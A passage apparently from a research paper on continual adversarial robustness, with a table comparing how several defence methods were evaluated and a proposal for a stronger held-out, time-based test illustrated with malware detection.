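|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised continual robust training | No, from 2018 and 2019 | Yes | Training |
| CAD | No | No, always on the original model | No recovery time |
| RobustDA | No new kind of attack | Yes | Retraining on the device |
| ACAT | No, one attack throughout | None described | Classification |
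| COPA | Six held-out variants, from the same benchmark | None described | No recovery time |
| EvoSafety | Held out from training, but chosen by the designers | Only from its own trained attacker | No recovery time |

A stronger test would have one group build the update method and another choose the attacks. The first group would fix the method and all its settings on a set date. The second would then pick attacks published after that date and release them one by one without notice. For each attack, they would rerun it against every updated model and measure the time from its release until robustness had recovered on the device itself.

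Malware detection would suit this design because malware collections often record when each sample appeared. A developer could train a detector on all samples up to January, update it monthly and test each version on the following month's samples. Many new samples differ from old ones but weren't designed to evade a particular detector, so the test would also need attackers who try to evade each month's update.
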